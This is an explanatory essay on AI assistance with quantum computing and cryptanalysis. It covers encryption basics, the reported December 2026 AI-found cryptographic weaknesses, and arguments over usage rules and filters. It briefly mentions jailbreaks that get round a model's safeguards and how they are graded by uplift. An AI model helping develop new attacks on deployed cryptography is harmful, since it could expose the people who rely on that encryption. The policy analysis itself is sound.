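# Judging the risk of AI help with quantum computing and cryptanalysis

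## Encryption, quantum computers and the weaknesses AI found in 2026

Cryptanalysis is the study of how to break encryption or forge digital signatures. Attackers practise it, and so do mathematicians who test new designs before anyone relies on them. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, two American AI companies, found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The US government then told the operators of its most sensitive networks to replace their older encryption faster. The findings made it more pressing for people who build or regulate AI models to decide which requests about quantum computing and code-breaking a model should answer. Some people want models to answer openly, others want them to refuse work on new attacks, and American officials have considered putting the research under government control.

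### What encryption does and why it holds

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* lists bank logins, private calls and chats, Wi-Fi networks, cars and city power grids among its uses.

The oldest kind of encryption is the symmetric cipher, in which both sides share one secret key. The current standard is AES, with keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits. An attacker who tries every 128-bit key faces 2^128 possibilities, a 39-digit number. Symmetric ciphers are fast and hard to break, but the two sides must agree on the key beforehand, and a customer visiting a shop's website for the first time has had no chance to do that.

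Public-key cryptography removes that obstacle. Each party has a pair of keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. To make a digital signature, the holder signs with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography are the common kinds of public-key cryptography.

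A browser uses all of this in under a second when it connects to a bank's website. The bank's server sends its public key with a signature from an organisation the browser trusts, and the browser checks the signature to make sure that the server belongs to the bank. The two machines then use public-key methods to agree on a fresh secret key, which a symmetric cipher uses to protect everything they send after that. An attacker who could forge the signature could pose as the bank, and one who could undo the key agreement would have the secret key and could read the session, however strong the symmetric cipher.

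Public-key methods depend on calculations that are easy in one direction and, as far as anyone knows, very hard in the other. Multiplying 53 by 61 to get 3,233 is quick with pencil and paper, but finding the two factors from 3,233 takes some trial and error. RSA uses the same asymmetry with numbers far too large for trial and error. In RSA-2048, which protects much of the web, the number to factor has 2,048 bits, or 617 decimal digits. Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a different problem, called the discrete logarithm. An operation repeated a secret number of times gives a public result, and the attacker has to work out the number of repetitions.

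No one has proved that these problems are hard. The case for trusting them is that capable people have tried for decades to solve them quickly and have failed. As Anthropic (2026) put it in a joint statement with OpenAI, "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". How much trust they earn therefore depends on who, or what, is making the attempts. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes rumours in late November that AI models were close to settling P versus NP, a 55-year-old question about whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. A "yes" that came with a practical method for solving such problems would undermine almost all the encryption described here. The rumours understandably frightened people, but the question is still open.

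Cryptographers speak of a weakness, or even a break, whenever someone finds a method faster than the design was supposed to allow, so readers can't tell from either word alone whether an attack is practical. In 2011 Andrey Bogdanov, Dmitry Khovratovich and Christian Rechberger published a way to recover an AES-128 key about four times faster than by trying every key. That was still far too slow to use, and AES stayed the standard. Other breaks can let someone read real messages using rented computers.

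Programmers can patch a bug in one product without changing any others, but a mathematical weakness in an encryption method affects every product that uses it, including those whose programmers made no mistakes. The fix is a longer key or a different method.

### What Shor's algorithm would break

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can hold combinations of 0 and 1 and can influence one another in ways that ordinary bits cannot. This gives it no advantage on most tasks but an enormous one on a few. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found that those few include factoring and computing discrete logarithms.

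A large and reliable enough quantum computer running Shor's algorithm would break RSA, elliptic-curve cryptography and the older Diffie–Hellman method of agreeing on keys. Nearly all the public-key cryptography used on the internet before the 2020s, including digital signatures, relied on these methods. Longer keys would give little protection. Doubling the length of an RSA key puts it far out of reach of the best published factoring methods for ordinary computers. But with Shor's algorithm, the work grows roughly as the cube of the key's length, so doubling the length multiplies the attacker's work by only about eight.

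Symmetric ciphers would survive quantum attacks, and so would hash functions, which reduce a file to a short fingerprint and are also needed for signatures. The best general quantum attack on them, which Lov Grover published in 1996, in effect halves the length of the key, so a search for a 256-bit AES key would still take about 2^128 steps. In March, Stern (2026), who leads the work on quantum resistance at the US National Security Agency (NSA), presented a list of quantum-resistant methods in which AES-256 and the larger hash functions are unchanged and only the public-key entries are new.

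Those entries belong to post-quantum cryptography, public-key methods that run on ordinary computers and that their designers intend to resist quantum ones. The main replacements are ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. Both rest on problems about lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, for which no one has published an efficient attack, quantum or otherwise. As with factoring, people believe these problems are hard because attempts to solve them efficiently have failed, but those attempts go back fewer years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets American civilian standards for cryptography, issued the first post-quantum standards in 2024.

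Replacing the older methods with post-quantum ones is called migration. The NSA's public guide *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (October 2026) compares it to changing every lock in a city while the city is still operating. Migration was already under way before the events of December. President Trump had signed an executive order in June to speed it up, and the White House budget office (OMB) issued a memorandum, *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026), telling each federal agency to draw up a plan.

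No one has publicly shown a quantum computer that could run Shor's algorithm against a key in real use. Researchers calculate how large such a machine would have to be, and call these calculations resource estimates. The main reason to act now is that an adversary can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it once such a machine exists.

### Three kinds of question, and what an answer adds

A person who asks an AI model about "quantum computing and encryption" may want any of three rather different things.

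Many questions are about quantum computing in general, such as how a qubit works, how to correct its errors, or how to simulate a molecule. Most of the field has nothing to do with encryption. Where there is a connection, it is indirect, because better error correction would help every long quantum computation, including Shor's algorithm.

Other questions concern quantum attacks on encryption, such as how many qubits an attack on a given key would need, or whether some quantum algorithm threatens lattices. An answer may be important without putting anyone at immediate risk, because no existing machine can carry out the attack. One example is the research Anthropic published on 30 November 2026, in which an unreleased model found a theoretical quantum attack on the lattice methods behind the new standards. The company wrote that the results had no practical consequences for today's security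 systems but lowered its long-term confidence in one family of lattices. Outside cryptographers judged the attack interesting but impractical.

Other attacks run on ordinary computers, so the attacker doesn't have to wait for a quantum computer to be built. If such an attack needs little enough computing power, anyone who learns the method can use it immediately against deployed cryptography, meaning the methods that protect real systems now, as opposed to candidate designs and deliberately weakened test versions. A refusal policy that treats the word "quantum" as the main warning sign would therefore put its strictest controls in the wrong place.

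Almost everything in these fields is dual-use, meaning that attackers and defenders can use the same knowledge. Suppose someone asks a model how to find which of a company's web servers still use 1,024-bit RSA keys, a length that NIST retired more than a decade ago. An administrator needs the answer to replace the keys, but an intruder could use it to pick a target, and the question alone doesn't show which of them is asking.

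What it can estimate is the uplift, which is how much its help raises a person's chance of doing harm compared with what that person could do without it. As a subtraction:

uplift = (chance of harm with the AI's help) − (chance of harm without it)

In the example, the uplift is close to zero because free scanning tools already provide the same help. If an intruder had a 2 per cent chance of success alone and 2.1 per cent after talking to the model (invented figures), the model would have added a tenth of a percentage point. If the model had instead worked out a new and practical method for breaking keys that everyone still trusts, almost anyone's chance of success without it would be near zero, and nearly all of the danger would be uplift. Uplift also depends on the person. An explanation of textbook material helps a novice but not an intelligence agency's mathematicians, who might gain a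 great deal from one original idea.

Uplift doesn't measure the good that the same answer does. The administrator who replaces the old keys is safer for having asked, and a policy based only on uplift would leave out that benefit.

### The warnings of December 2026

On Wednesday 2 December the NSA advised the owners of national security systems, the networks that carry classified and military information, to "immediately accelerate" their migration. The agency cited the familiar threat from quantum computers, but also said that "Frontier SI companies" had told the government about recent discoveries that affected the security of some cryptographic systems in current use. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for advanced AI.) Edoardo Persichetti, a mathematician at Florida Atlantic University who works on cryptography, told Paoletto that such a warning was "quite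 rare" and had surprised him.

The same day, the NSA issued a calmer statement with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Office of the National Cyber Director. In consultation with the companies, they had concluded that the recent advances did "not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography concerned. The two messages are compatible, although many readers thought they conflicted. An organisation that needs years to replace its encryption has reason to hurry even when nobody can attack it this month. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the call for faster migration in a separate statement.

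The NSA also published technical guidance, and people soon began to search it for clues, though it was a doubtful source of them. *Feds*, a report by Matishak and Martin (2026) for the news site The Record, explained that the agency had told operators to find and remove several cryptographic methods, some of them common on websites and in cryptocurrencies. None of those methods is currently approved for national security systems, and the agency did not claim that anyone had broken or weakened them.

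The government's warning concerned a discovery separate from Anthropic's lattice papers, but the two were easy to confuse because the papers had appeared only two days earlier. On 3 December, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that the discovery concerned other algorithms, "currently in use", and was "not in the same ballpark" as the published research. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, Whitehouse called the discovery new and valid. He saw no immediate threat, did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it, and said that people in general should not worry about their bank accounts. Prime Minister Andy Burnham's office similarly said that the risk to encryption might be serious but was neither imminent nor pervasive, according to The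 News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026).

The British confirmation is the strongest public evidence from outside the United States that the findings are real, but it is not fully independent. The NCSC learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and Whitehouse did not describe how his staff had checked it. The NCSC kept its migration timetable, with the highest-priority systems due by the end of 2030, but it told organisations in its post *Cryptographic agility* that cryptography was developing more quickly than they were used to.

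Later on 3 December, NIST (2026) published a short statement saying that it had assessed the results "reported by Anthropic" and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It urged organisations to speed up their migration, starting with high-risk and critical systems. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, noticed that the sentence about confidence appears to refer to the published lattice papers and so doesn't address the private disclosures. Any assurance about those had to come later, from the companies.

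The *Financial Times* reported, citing two people familiar with the disclosures, that the findings had not broken RSA-2048. bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) and Sina Finance's *英媒：AI巨头研究成果引发美安全局的加密警告 但未攻破RSA* (2026) carried the newspaper's account. In the Sina Finance article, one of the newspaper's sources complains that people had confused Anthropic's published work, which was minor, with the more serious disclosures. The report about RSA is somewhat reassuring, but its sources are anonymous, no official has repeated it on the record, and it covers only one method at one key length. Bitcoin, whose owners authorise payments with digital signatures, still fell at one point that day by about 15 per cent, to around $51,000, although bloomingbit found no public evidence that the findings could expose any wallet's private key.

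On Saturday 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that Anthropic published that the government had been referring to their work. Researchers at the two companies had "separately found" the weaknesses "in recent months". The flaws were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. They did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics, and were unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies had promptly reported the flaws to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

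They also said that both had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and that both were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They had brought the migration of their own systems forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing sooner. The earlier migration is some evidence of how they see the risk, because it costs money and they know what the weaknesses are. It is consistent with a judgement that the danger is real and some distance off, but equally consistent with general caution about AI progress.

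The White House circulated the statement, and an American official told Caputo and colleagues, "Bank accounts are not being drained." Neither the companies nor the agencies have named the affected algorithms or the models that took part, and they have given no figure for how long an attack would take or what it would cost. The companies wrote that they would not release their methods or "exact discovery timelines". Whitehouse declined to tell reporters whether the threat involved quantum computers.

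Press reports give details that the official record does not. On 7 December the *New York Times*, relying on unnamed sources, reported that the weakness concerned elliptic-curve cryptography. *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) adds, also from the newspaper, that Anthropic had known since at least October and that OpenAI managed to "replicate" the finding in November. That word is hard to reconcile with the companies' own phrase, "separately found", and the difference matters for judging how easily a third laboratory might make the same discovery. Outside cryptographers cannot settle the question. As Soghoian understands it, those who have seen the details are sworn to secrecy.

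## The case for answering openly

In the first week of December, several people who work on encryption or technology policy argued that AI should do more cryptanalysis, and that holding it back would make everyone less safe. Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT mathematician who shared the 2012 Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, wrote that people should welcome discoveries like Anthropic's lattice attack rather than fear them (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, warned that Americans would be more exposed to attack if researchers were less able to look for flaws (Castro, 2026, *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*). Large companies and independent experts also insisted that controls would hurt national security,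 according to *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026). But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a podcast on 6 December that the government was right to decide how such research proceeds.

Castro was responding to reports that the NSA might require security clearances for this research, limit what customers can do with commercial models and demand a first look at findings. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) summarises these proposals. Both Castro and Goldwasser therefore wrote about research, and hardly at all about what a chatbot should tell a stranger. Both favour responsible disclosure, which in practice usually means coordinated disclosure, or telling those who can fix a weakness before telling the public. Goldwasser accepts caution about when to publish a discovery but rejects slowing the research that leads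 to it. Only some of the arguments for openness also support having models help the general public.

### Encryption earns trust by surviving attack

1. The evidence for the main encryption methods is that attempts to break them have failed.
2. This evidence is stronger when more people try, with better tools, and report what they find.
3. AI models are now among the best tools.
4. Therefore models should help people attack encryption.

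In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, wrote in a French military journal that an army's cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures everything about it except the key. An army can change a key in minutes, but replacing a whole system takes far longer, and sooner or later someone loses a codebook or changes sides. Cryptographers call this requirement Kerckhoffs's principle. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later shortened it to "the enemy knows the system".

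Modern cryptographers went further than Kerckhoffs by publishing their designs. If a design has to be safe even when the enemy knows it, publishing it gives away little and attracts unpaid testers. To choose AES, NIST invited designs in 1997, published fifteen of them and let cryptographers, including the rival designers, attack them until it picked a winner in 2000. In the later contest for post-quantum methods, cryptographers broke two of the surviving candidates, Rainbow and SIKE, on ordinary computers in 2022, after more than four years of official review. Breaking the smallest version of SIKE took about an hour. Hardly anyone relied on either design, so the breaks did little harm. In July 2026 an unreleased Anthropic model found a serious weakness in HAWK, a signature design that NIST was still considering and that was not yet in use.

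AI strengthens the argument in one respect. Public-key cryptography depends on a handful of mathematical problems that only a small community has studied closely. If models can find what that community missed, decades of failed human attempts to break these methods are weaker evidence of security than they seemed. Researchers can learn how well the methods withstand attackers who use models only by testing them with models too. Goldwasser makes the general point that confidence should rest on a system's ability to withstand scrutiny and adapt, "not on the absence of attacks".

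Goldwasser also co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption that lets customers compute on data without decrypting it. Such products usually rely on lattices, so the company would suffer if people lost trust in lattices. This is a reason to treat Goldwasser's reassurances about lattices with some care, but it applies less to the call for more people to attack them.

Castro's evidence is the Clipper Chip, which the Clinton administration proposed in 1993 to encrypt phone calls while government agencies held copies of the keys. Although the chip's cipher was classified, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a serious flaw in the system, and the administration eventually gave up the plan. The flaw let users shut the government out but did not let strangers listen in, so the example shows that officials can design a system badly, not that this one endangered its users' calls.

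Castro's other example, which is closer to the point, is Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that NIST standardised and the NSA had influenced. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers showed publicly that it could contain a back door, yet some companies went on using it until Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013 made the suspicion hard to ignore. Open review had found the problem, but nobody was obliged to act on it. The episode also explains some of the present distrust of the NSA, which breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that outsiders never know whether "the sword or the shield" is in charge.

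Almost all the successes of open review, however, come from designs that were not yet in wide use. A flaw in a deployed method exposes its users until they replace it, which can take years. Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues publicly broke a hash function called MD5 in 2004. Eight years later, investigators found that spies had used a weakness in MD5 to make a surveillance program, Flame, pass as genuine Microsoft software. The argument is therefore a strong reason to help people test candidates and weakened versions, but a weaker reason to help them attack the methods that banks and hospitals use today.

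Justified trust in encryption also depends on people reporting the flaws they find. A chatbot user who finds a flaw and keeps it secret adds nothing to that trust. This argument supports helping researchers, including students and amateurs who intend to publish or disclose their findings, but it doesn't cover every user.

### Adversaries will look anyway

1. A mathematical weakness is there whether or not anyone has found it.
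2. Foreign governments and companies have good mathematicians and good AI models, and American restrictions do not bind them.
3. Therefore, if American models do not help to find a weakness, an adversary may well find it first, and the people who rely on the method will be the last to know.

Goldwasser doubts that mathematical discoveries will stay within national borders or inside a few laboratories. Soghoian told Reuters more bluntly that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" (report carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). Oreskovic also asks whether American rules would make the world safer while China remained free to continue (*The NSA looks to tighten its grip on AI companies and research*, 2026).

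One of Reuters's anonymous sources said that Anthropic had lost nearly two months to a pause that the NSA requested, and that by some estimates Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. On those figures, the pause would have used up about two-thirds of the lead. But the 90-day estimate is about general capability, and no public evidence shows how far anyone in China has got with cryptanalysis.

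The argument that someone else would find a flaw anyway depends largely on how soon they would find it and how long the flawed method takes to replace. Suppose an American company could find a flaw in a cryptographic method this year and a foreign laboratory would need three more years (invented figures). If most organisations can replace the method within two years, waiting would protect them, because there would be little left to attack by the time the foreign laboratory succeeded. If replacement takes ten years, early discovery and a quiet warning would protect them better. Secrets in cryptography can last much longer than three years. IBM's cryptographers kept one powerful technique to themselves from 1974 until academics published it around 1990.

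By working out new attacks, the research can also give adversaries something to steal. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that some intelligence officials fear China could take the laboratories' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. This risk doesn't defeat the case for doing the research, but it makes that case depend on the security of the company doing it.

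The adversary in this argument is also a capable state. A criminal gang without mathematicians would probably not find a new attack on its own. The argument supports giving strong tools to people who defend encryption professionally. It supports answering every chatbot user only when the material is already easy to get, such as a textbook account of Shor's algorithm, because refusing would not keep it from an adversary.

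### Restrictions bind honest people first

1. A company can restrict only its own models, and a government only the people within its reach.
2. Someone who intends harm can lie about the purpose of a request or switch to a model without the restriction, while honest people mostly accept a refusal.
3. Therefore restrictions take more away from defenders than from attackers.

The NSA's proposals have already given critics examples of restrictions that could affect people who are not plausible attackers. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) describes a directive that would cut academic researchers off from AI tools for work on encryption and leave that work to the agency and people it approves. One of Reuters's sources said the government might classify the work of some cryptographers from outside the United States, who could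 then not lawfully read their own work.

The record of earlier controls gives the argument some support. *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* (Sherman, 2026) finds that export controls on software and data have fared far worse than those on physical goods. In the 1990s, the United States restricted the export of strong encryption. Supporters of PGP, a program for encrypting email, printed its source code as a book, which they could legally send abroad, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a computer. Companies that obeyed the rules built deliberately weak encryption into products for foreign customers. In 2015, researchers discovered that many web servers still accepted this weak encryption, which left users open to attack some fifteen years after the government had relaxed the rules.

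Hosted AI models are easier to control than a printed book. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, the numbers that make it work, but argues that controls can still succeed at the right chokepoints. The strongest models run on their makers' servers, so those companies can refuse requests. An attacker who turns to a weaker model may fail or take longer. A company can also give vetted researchers more help than it gives the public. But it then has to decide who counts as a researcher, and a doctoral student in Nairobi may find it harder to prove they qualify than a professor at MIT.

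Even so, this argument accounts for ordinary users better than the others do. Most people who ask a chatbot about encryption presumably want to pass an exam, fix a server or understand the news, and a blunt restriction would affect all of them to stop a few. The argument works best against refusals of common questions. It is much weaker against a narrow refusal to develop new attacks on deployed cryptography, because few people outside research have an honest need for such attacks.

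### A migration is the best time to find flaws

1. An organisation can change its choice of encryption cheaply while it is still planning, but at great cost once it has built the method into millions of devices.
2. Governments and companies are choosing and installing replacements now.
3. Therefore a flaw that someone finds now does more good than the same flaw found in ten years' time.

Some cryptographers took this view of Anthropic's July results on HAWK and a weakened version of AES. NIST was still comparing designs, so it was a good time for a powerful new way of testing them to arrive. If things go well, the methods that survive will have withstood attacks more thorough than those RSA had faced when people began to rely on it. Even bad news about the older methods can help, by getting people to switch to newer ones. According to Geo News, the announcement of 2 December prompted Google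 and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, to speed up their own plans.

But the argument applies much better to new methods than to old ones. During a migration, most systems still use the encryption they are replacing, so anyone who finds a practical attack on it has many targets. News of a flaw can also make engineers hurry, which leads to mistakes. Soghoian, who opposes the restrictions, told Democracy Now! that the upgrade "shouldn't have happened in this rushed manner" and that the government should give clearer information.

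A more serious possibility is that the replacements will fail as well. Pimpale (2026), in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, argues that public-key encryption depends on shaky mathematical assumptions, which AI might break. In 1995 the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo used the name Minicrypt for a hypothetical world in which symmetric ciphers and digital signatures work but public-key encryption is impossible. No published result shows that we live in Minicrypt. If we did, it would still be better to find out during a migration than afterwards, but there would be no secure public-key encryption to migrate to.

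EconoTimes' *Goldwasser Urges Faster Post-Quantum Preparation as AI Advances* (2026) reports that Goldwasser's recommendations include using cryptographic methods with different mathematical foundations and building systems that can switch between them. An organisation that did this could withstand a break of lattice-based cryptography, though not a break of every family at once.

The migration argument justifies searching for new flaws only for people who would report them to NIST or to the makers of the affected products. But the migration also creates a lot of ordinary work for administrators, who have to find old keys, and programmers, who have to install ML-KEM correctly. Few of them are cryptographers, and they will need to ask which methods are weak and why.

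## The case for refusing work on new attacks

The administrator looking for old keys and the programmer installing ML-KEM need a model that is good at cryptography and answers questions about it freely, but they don't need a new way to break RSA. Anthropic and OpenAI have both moved towards a position based on this difference: a model should teach cryptography, including textbook attacks, and help people install and repair it, but should not invent attacks on methods people rely on.

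Anthropic added a version of this to its rules on 8 December 2026, three days after the joint statement. A few words in that version determine which mathematicians and engineers can still get help.

### What Anthropic's rule prohibits

Anthropic's *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* announced that the company had added a prohibition to its Usage Policy and extended its safeguards. The policy sets conditions that bind everyone who uses Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, and the safeguards include filters that block certain incoming requests. The policy and the filters differ slightly in what they cover.

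Under the new clause, customers may not use Claude to work out "novel or improved" ways of breaking cryptography that is "widely used". Nor may they use it to solve the mathematical problems that keep such cryptography secure.

The words "novel or improved" exclude existing knowledge, so a student can still ask how Shor's algorithm works or why MD5 failed. But the clause sets no minimum for the improvement. The 2011 attack on AES-128 would have counted, though it was far too slow to use. Better factoring software might count too. In 2020, Fabrice Boudot and colleagues factored RSA-250, an 829-bit challenge number, using about 2,700 years of processor time. Cryptographers use such records to judge how long keys should be. It is unclear whether the clause would let Claude help a team speed up its software for the next record.

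The CBS News headline *Anthropic bars Claude from being used to crack encryption* is broader than the clause. Someone who reads a stranger's messages by a well-known method would not break this clause, because they have developed nothing new, but they would break an older part of the policy that forbids unauthorised access to computer systems.

"Widely used" plainly covers RSA, elliptic curves and AES, but it is less clear whether it covers candidates and weakened versions. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported the July attacks on HAWK and on AES with fewer rounds. Neither attack affected a system in use. AES scrambles data in repeated rounds, and cryptographers attack shortened versions to see how much margin the full cipher has. A customer who did the same work today could argue that nobody uses HAWK or a shortened AES, but the filters might well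 block it, since a better attack on the short version is often a step towards attacking the full one.

The part about mathematical problems is the broadest, because it applies whether or not the user means to break anything. In 1801, Gauss urged mathematicians to find better ways to factor numbers, long before anyone used the problem to keep secrets. A number theorist with the same interest can no longer pursue a fast general method with Claude. Ignoring the user's purpose makes sense because a fast factoring method breaks RSA whatever its discoverer intended. But the restriction hinders pure mathematics, and Anthropic accepts that the filters may block legitimate work in number theory and computational complexity, the study of how difficult problems are to solve.

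The new filters run on three models, Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Presumably Anthropic chose the models most likely to succeed at developing new attacks. The policy applies to all Claude models, so a customer who developed a new attack with another one would break the rules, but the new filters would not apply.

The filters also cover attacks on the design of secure communication protocols. A protocol is the sequence of messages by which two machines agree on keys and check signatures, and it can be faulty even when every cipher in it is sound. Anthropic seems to have become stricter here. When it described the filters on an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, it classed research tests of protocols such as TLS, which protects web connections, as low-risk. It expected to allow many such requests but still to block a large fraction as a margin of safety. Testing a protocol does not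 always mean looking for a new way to break it, so the two positions may cover less of the same work than they appear to.

### The inclusion of post-quantum methods

The filters protect the post-quantum replacements as well as the older methods. Companies, including Anthropic, are hurrying to install ML-KEM and ML-DSA. If someone broke either one just after the switch, these companies would have to start again after years of work, probably with slower or less familiar methods.

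Even so, this is the hardest part of the rule to defend, because a flaw in the replacements does least harm if someone finds it during the migration. Anthropic and OpenAI used similar reasoning in their joint statement, where they defended testing their own models' cryptographic abilities partly on the ground that finding weaknesses early "gives defenders time to act". The lattice papers of 30 November came from that kind of research. An outside cryptographer who wants to build on those papers now has to do it by hand or with another company's model.

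A break of ML-KEM would be dangerous however good the motives of the person who found it, and early discovery helps only if the discoverer tells the right people. These are reasons to control who does the work and what they do with the results, but they don't show that nobody outside the AI companies should do it.

### What the rule leaves free

Anthropic does not intend to restrict adding encryption to an app, finding bugs in cryptographic code, or developing quantum algorithms unrelated to cryptography. It also wants customers to be able to replace outdated cipher suites (the sets of methods a server accepts) and fix weak random seeds (the starting values from which programs generate keys).

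A weak random seed can do as much damage as a mathematical flaw. In 2006 a programmer for Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, removed some code that looked faulty from its copy of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. For almost two years, the affected machines chose each key of a given type and length from only about 32,000 possibilities, even though the mathematics of RSA was sound. After Luciano Bello noticed the mistake in 2008, Debian released a patch and users made new keys. Errors like this are far more common than breakthroughs in number theory, so the freedom to look for them covers most of defenders' daily work.

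That freedom is limited, because Anthropic's other cybersecurity rules still apply. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in the version effective from 12 November, allows customers to look for flaws only in systems they own or have permission to test, or under a programme that invites outsiders to report bugs. On Fable 5, the company also aimed to block Claude from finding very complex flaws that other widely available models would miss, and from automatically writing exploits (programs that use a flaw to break in).

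The exception for quantum algorithms depends on what the algorithm is for. It allows a chemist to simulate a catalyst, and presumably allows work on better error correction, though that would eventually help anyone running Shor's algorithm. The ban covers new quantum attacks on lattices and, it seems, versions of Shor's algorithm that need fewer qubits. In the banned cases, the rule prevents a danger that is still years away but delays research that helps governments decide how fast to migrate.

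The policy doesn't forbid designing new cryptography, but Anthropic warns that the filters may block some of this work. Competent designers spend much of their time trying to break their own designs, and their requests for help with that can look very much like an attacker's.

### Why a flaw in the mathematics is different

In its account of the Fable 5 filters, Anthropic endorsed the security profession's long-standing view that finding flaws and disclosing them responsibly does more good than harm, because defenders gain more from knowing what to fix than attackers gain from the same report. Anyone defending the new rule has to explain why this doesn't hold for cryptography.

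This is because defenders need something they can fix. When a researcher reports a bug in a browser, its maker can often send out a patch within days, and most people's machines install it overnight. Nobody can patch a flaw in the mathematics of elliptic curves, so engineers have to replace the method in browsers, servers, payment terminals and cars, and a device can't use the new method until the machine at the other end supports it too. Even the highest-priority British systems have until the end of 2030 to switch. In the meantime, an attacker with a practical attack can use it against any product that shares the flaw, while many defenders can do nothing except try to speed up the replacement.

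Anthropic grades jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards, by uplift. Uplift is close to zero for a published attack and highest for a practical new one, which helps to explain why the rule draws its line at new attacks. One of Anthropic's examples is Log4Shell, a flaw that researchers disclosed in December 2021 in a widely used Java component. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell would have been severe before anyone else knew of the flaw, but would score zero today because every scanner detects it.

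The other half of the argument concerns the users. Anthropic wrote that only context separates honest penetration testing, in which professionals try to break into a client's systems with the client's agreement, from crime. A public model rarely has that context, because it usually has only a few paragraphs from someone it cannot identify, and a malicious user can write the same paragraphs a professor would.

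Some users are certainly malicious. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas of harm, including hacking, fraud and surveillance. The report is good evidence that criminals use public models, but weak evidence about cryptanalysis. A gang that uses Claude to write fraudulent emails hasn't shown any interest in original mathematics, and might not recognise a promising idea if the model produced one. The users most able to direct research in cryptanalysis are those employed by governments, which often have other ways of doing it.

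Much also depends on whether the models available to customers can find a serious attack. The discoveries that alarmed the NSA came from unreleased models. If the public ones are much weaker, the rule prevents little harm for now, and the burden it puts on number theorists and designers is harder to justify. If they are nearly as strong, or soon will be, waiting for a broken cipher as proof would be reckless. Anthropic gave the "accelerating" mathematical abilities of advanced models as its reason for the rule, which suggests that it was thinking at least partly about future models.

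### What other developers have published

In the joint statement, which OpenAI also posted on its own site, OpenAI and Anthropic made a general commitment to new safeguards for their "commercial and internal models". Anthropic's rule of 8 December carries out that commitment for its commercial models.

The written rules differ more. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version effective 20 November, contain no clause on cryptanalysis. They forbid the "compromise, or breach of another's system or property", including malicious or abusive cyber activity. In the terms for its vetted security customers, OpenAI defined cyber abuse as compromising an information system, and included dual-use work done with malicious intent or without authorisation. A mathematician who found a fast factoring method at home would not have compromised anyone's system or needed authorisation. Read literally, those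 terms would not forbid the work, although its result could expose millions of systems.

Anthropic's policy had the same gap until 8 December. The company had revised it only two months earlier, and Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) described most of the changes as clarifications. Under the section on hacking, whether work was allowed depended on whether the system's owner had agreed to it. That makes sense for a bank's website, but RSA has no owner, so no one can grant or refuse permission to attack it. The December clause closes the gap by prohibiting the activity regardless of consent.

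The two companies may be more alike in practice than their policies suggest, because OpenAI can block a request without a specific rule against it. But when a rule is published, the people it affects know beforehand what they may not do, and critics can argue about its wording, which they can't do with an unpublished filter.

OpenAI has reportedly gone further with its own staff. The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reported that Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, told researchers to stop using its AI on mathematical or algorithmic problems that might break cryptography. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption* attributed the instruction to a fear that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". A policy for customers does not cover staff, who have the strongest models, but an instruction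 like this does. It is separate from the pause that the NSA reportedly requested. The agency disputes that account, according to Barrett (2026) in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

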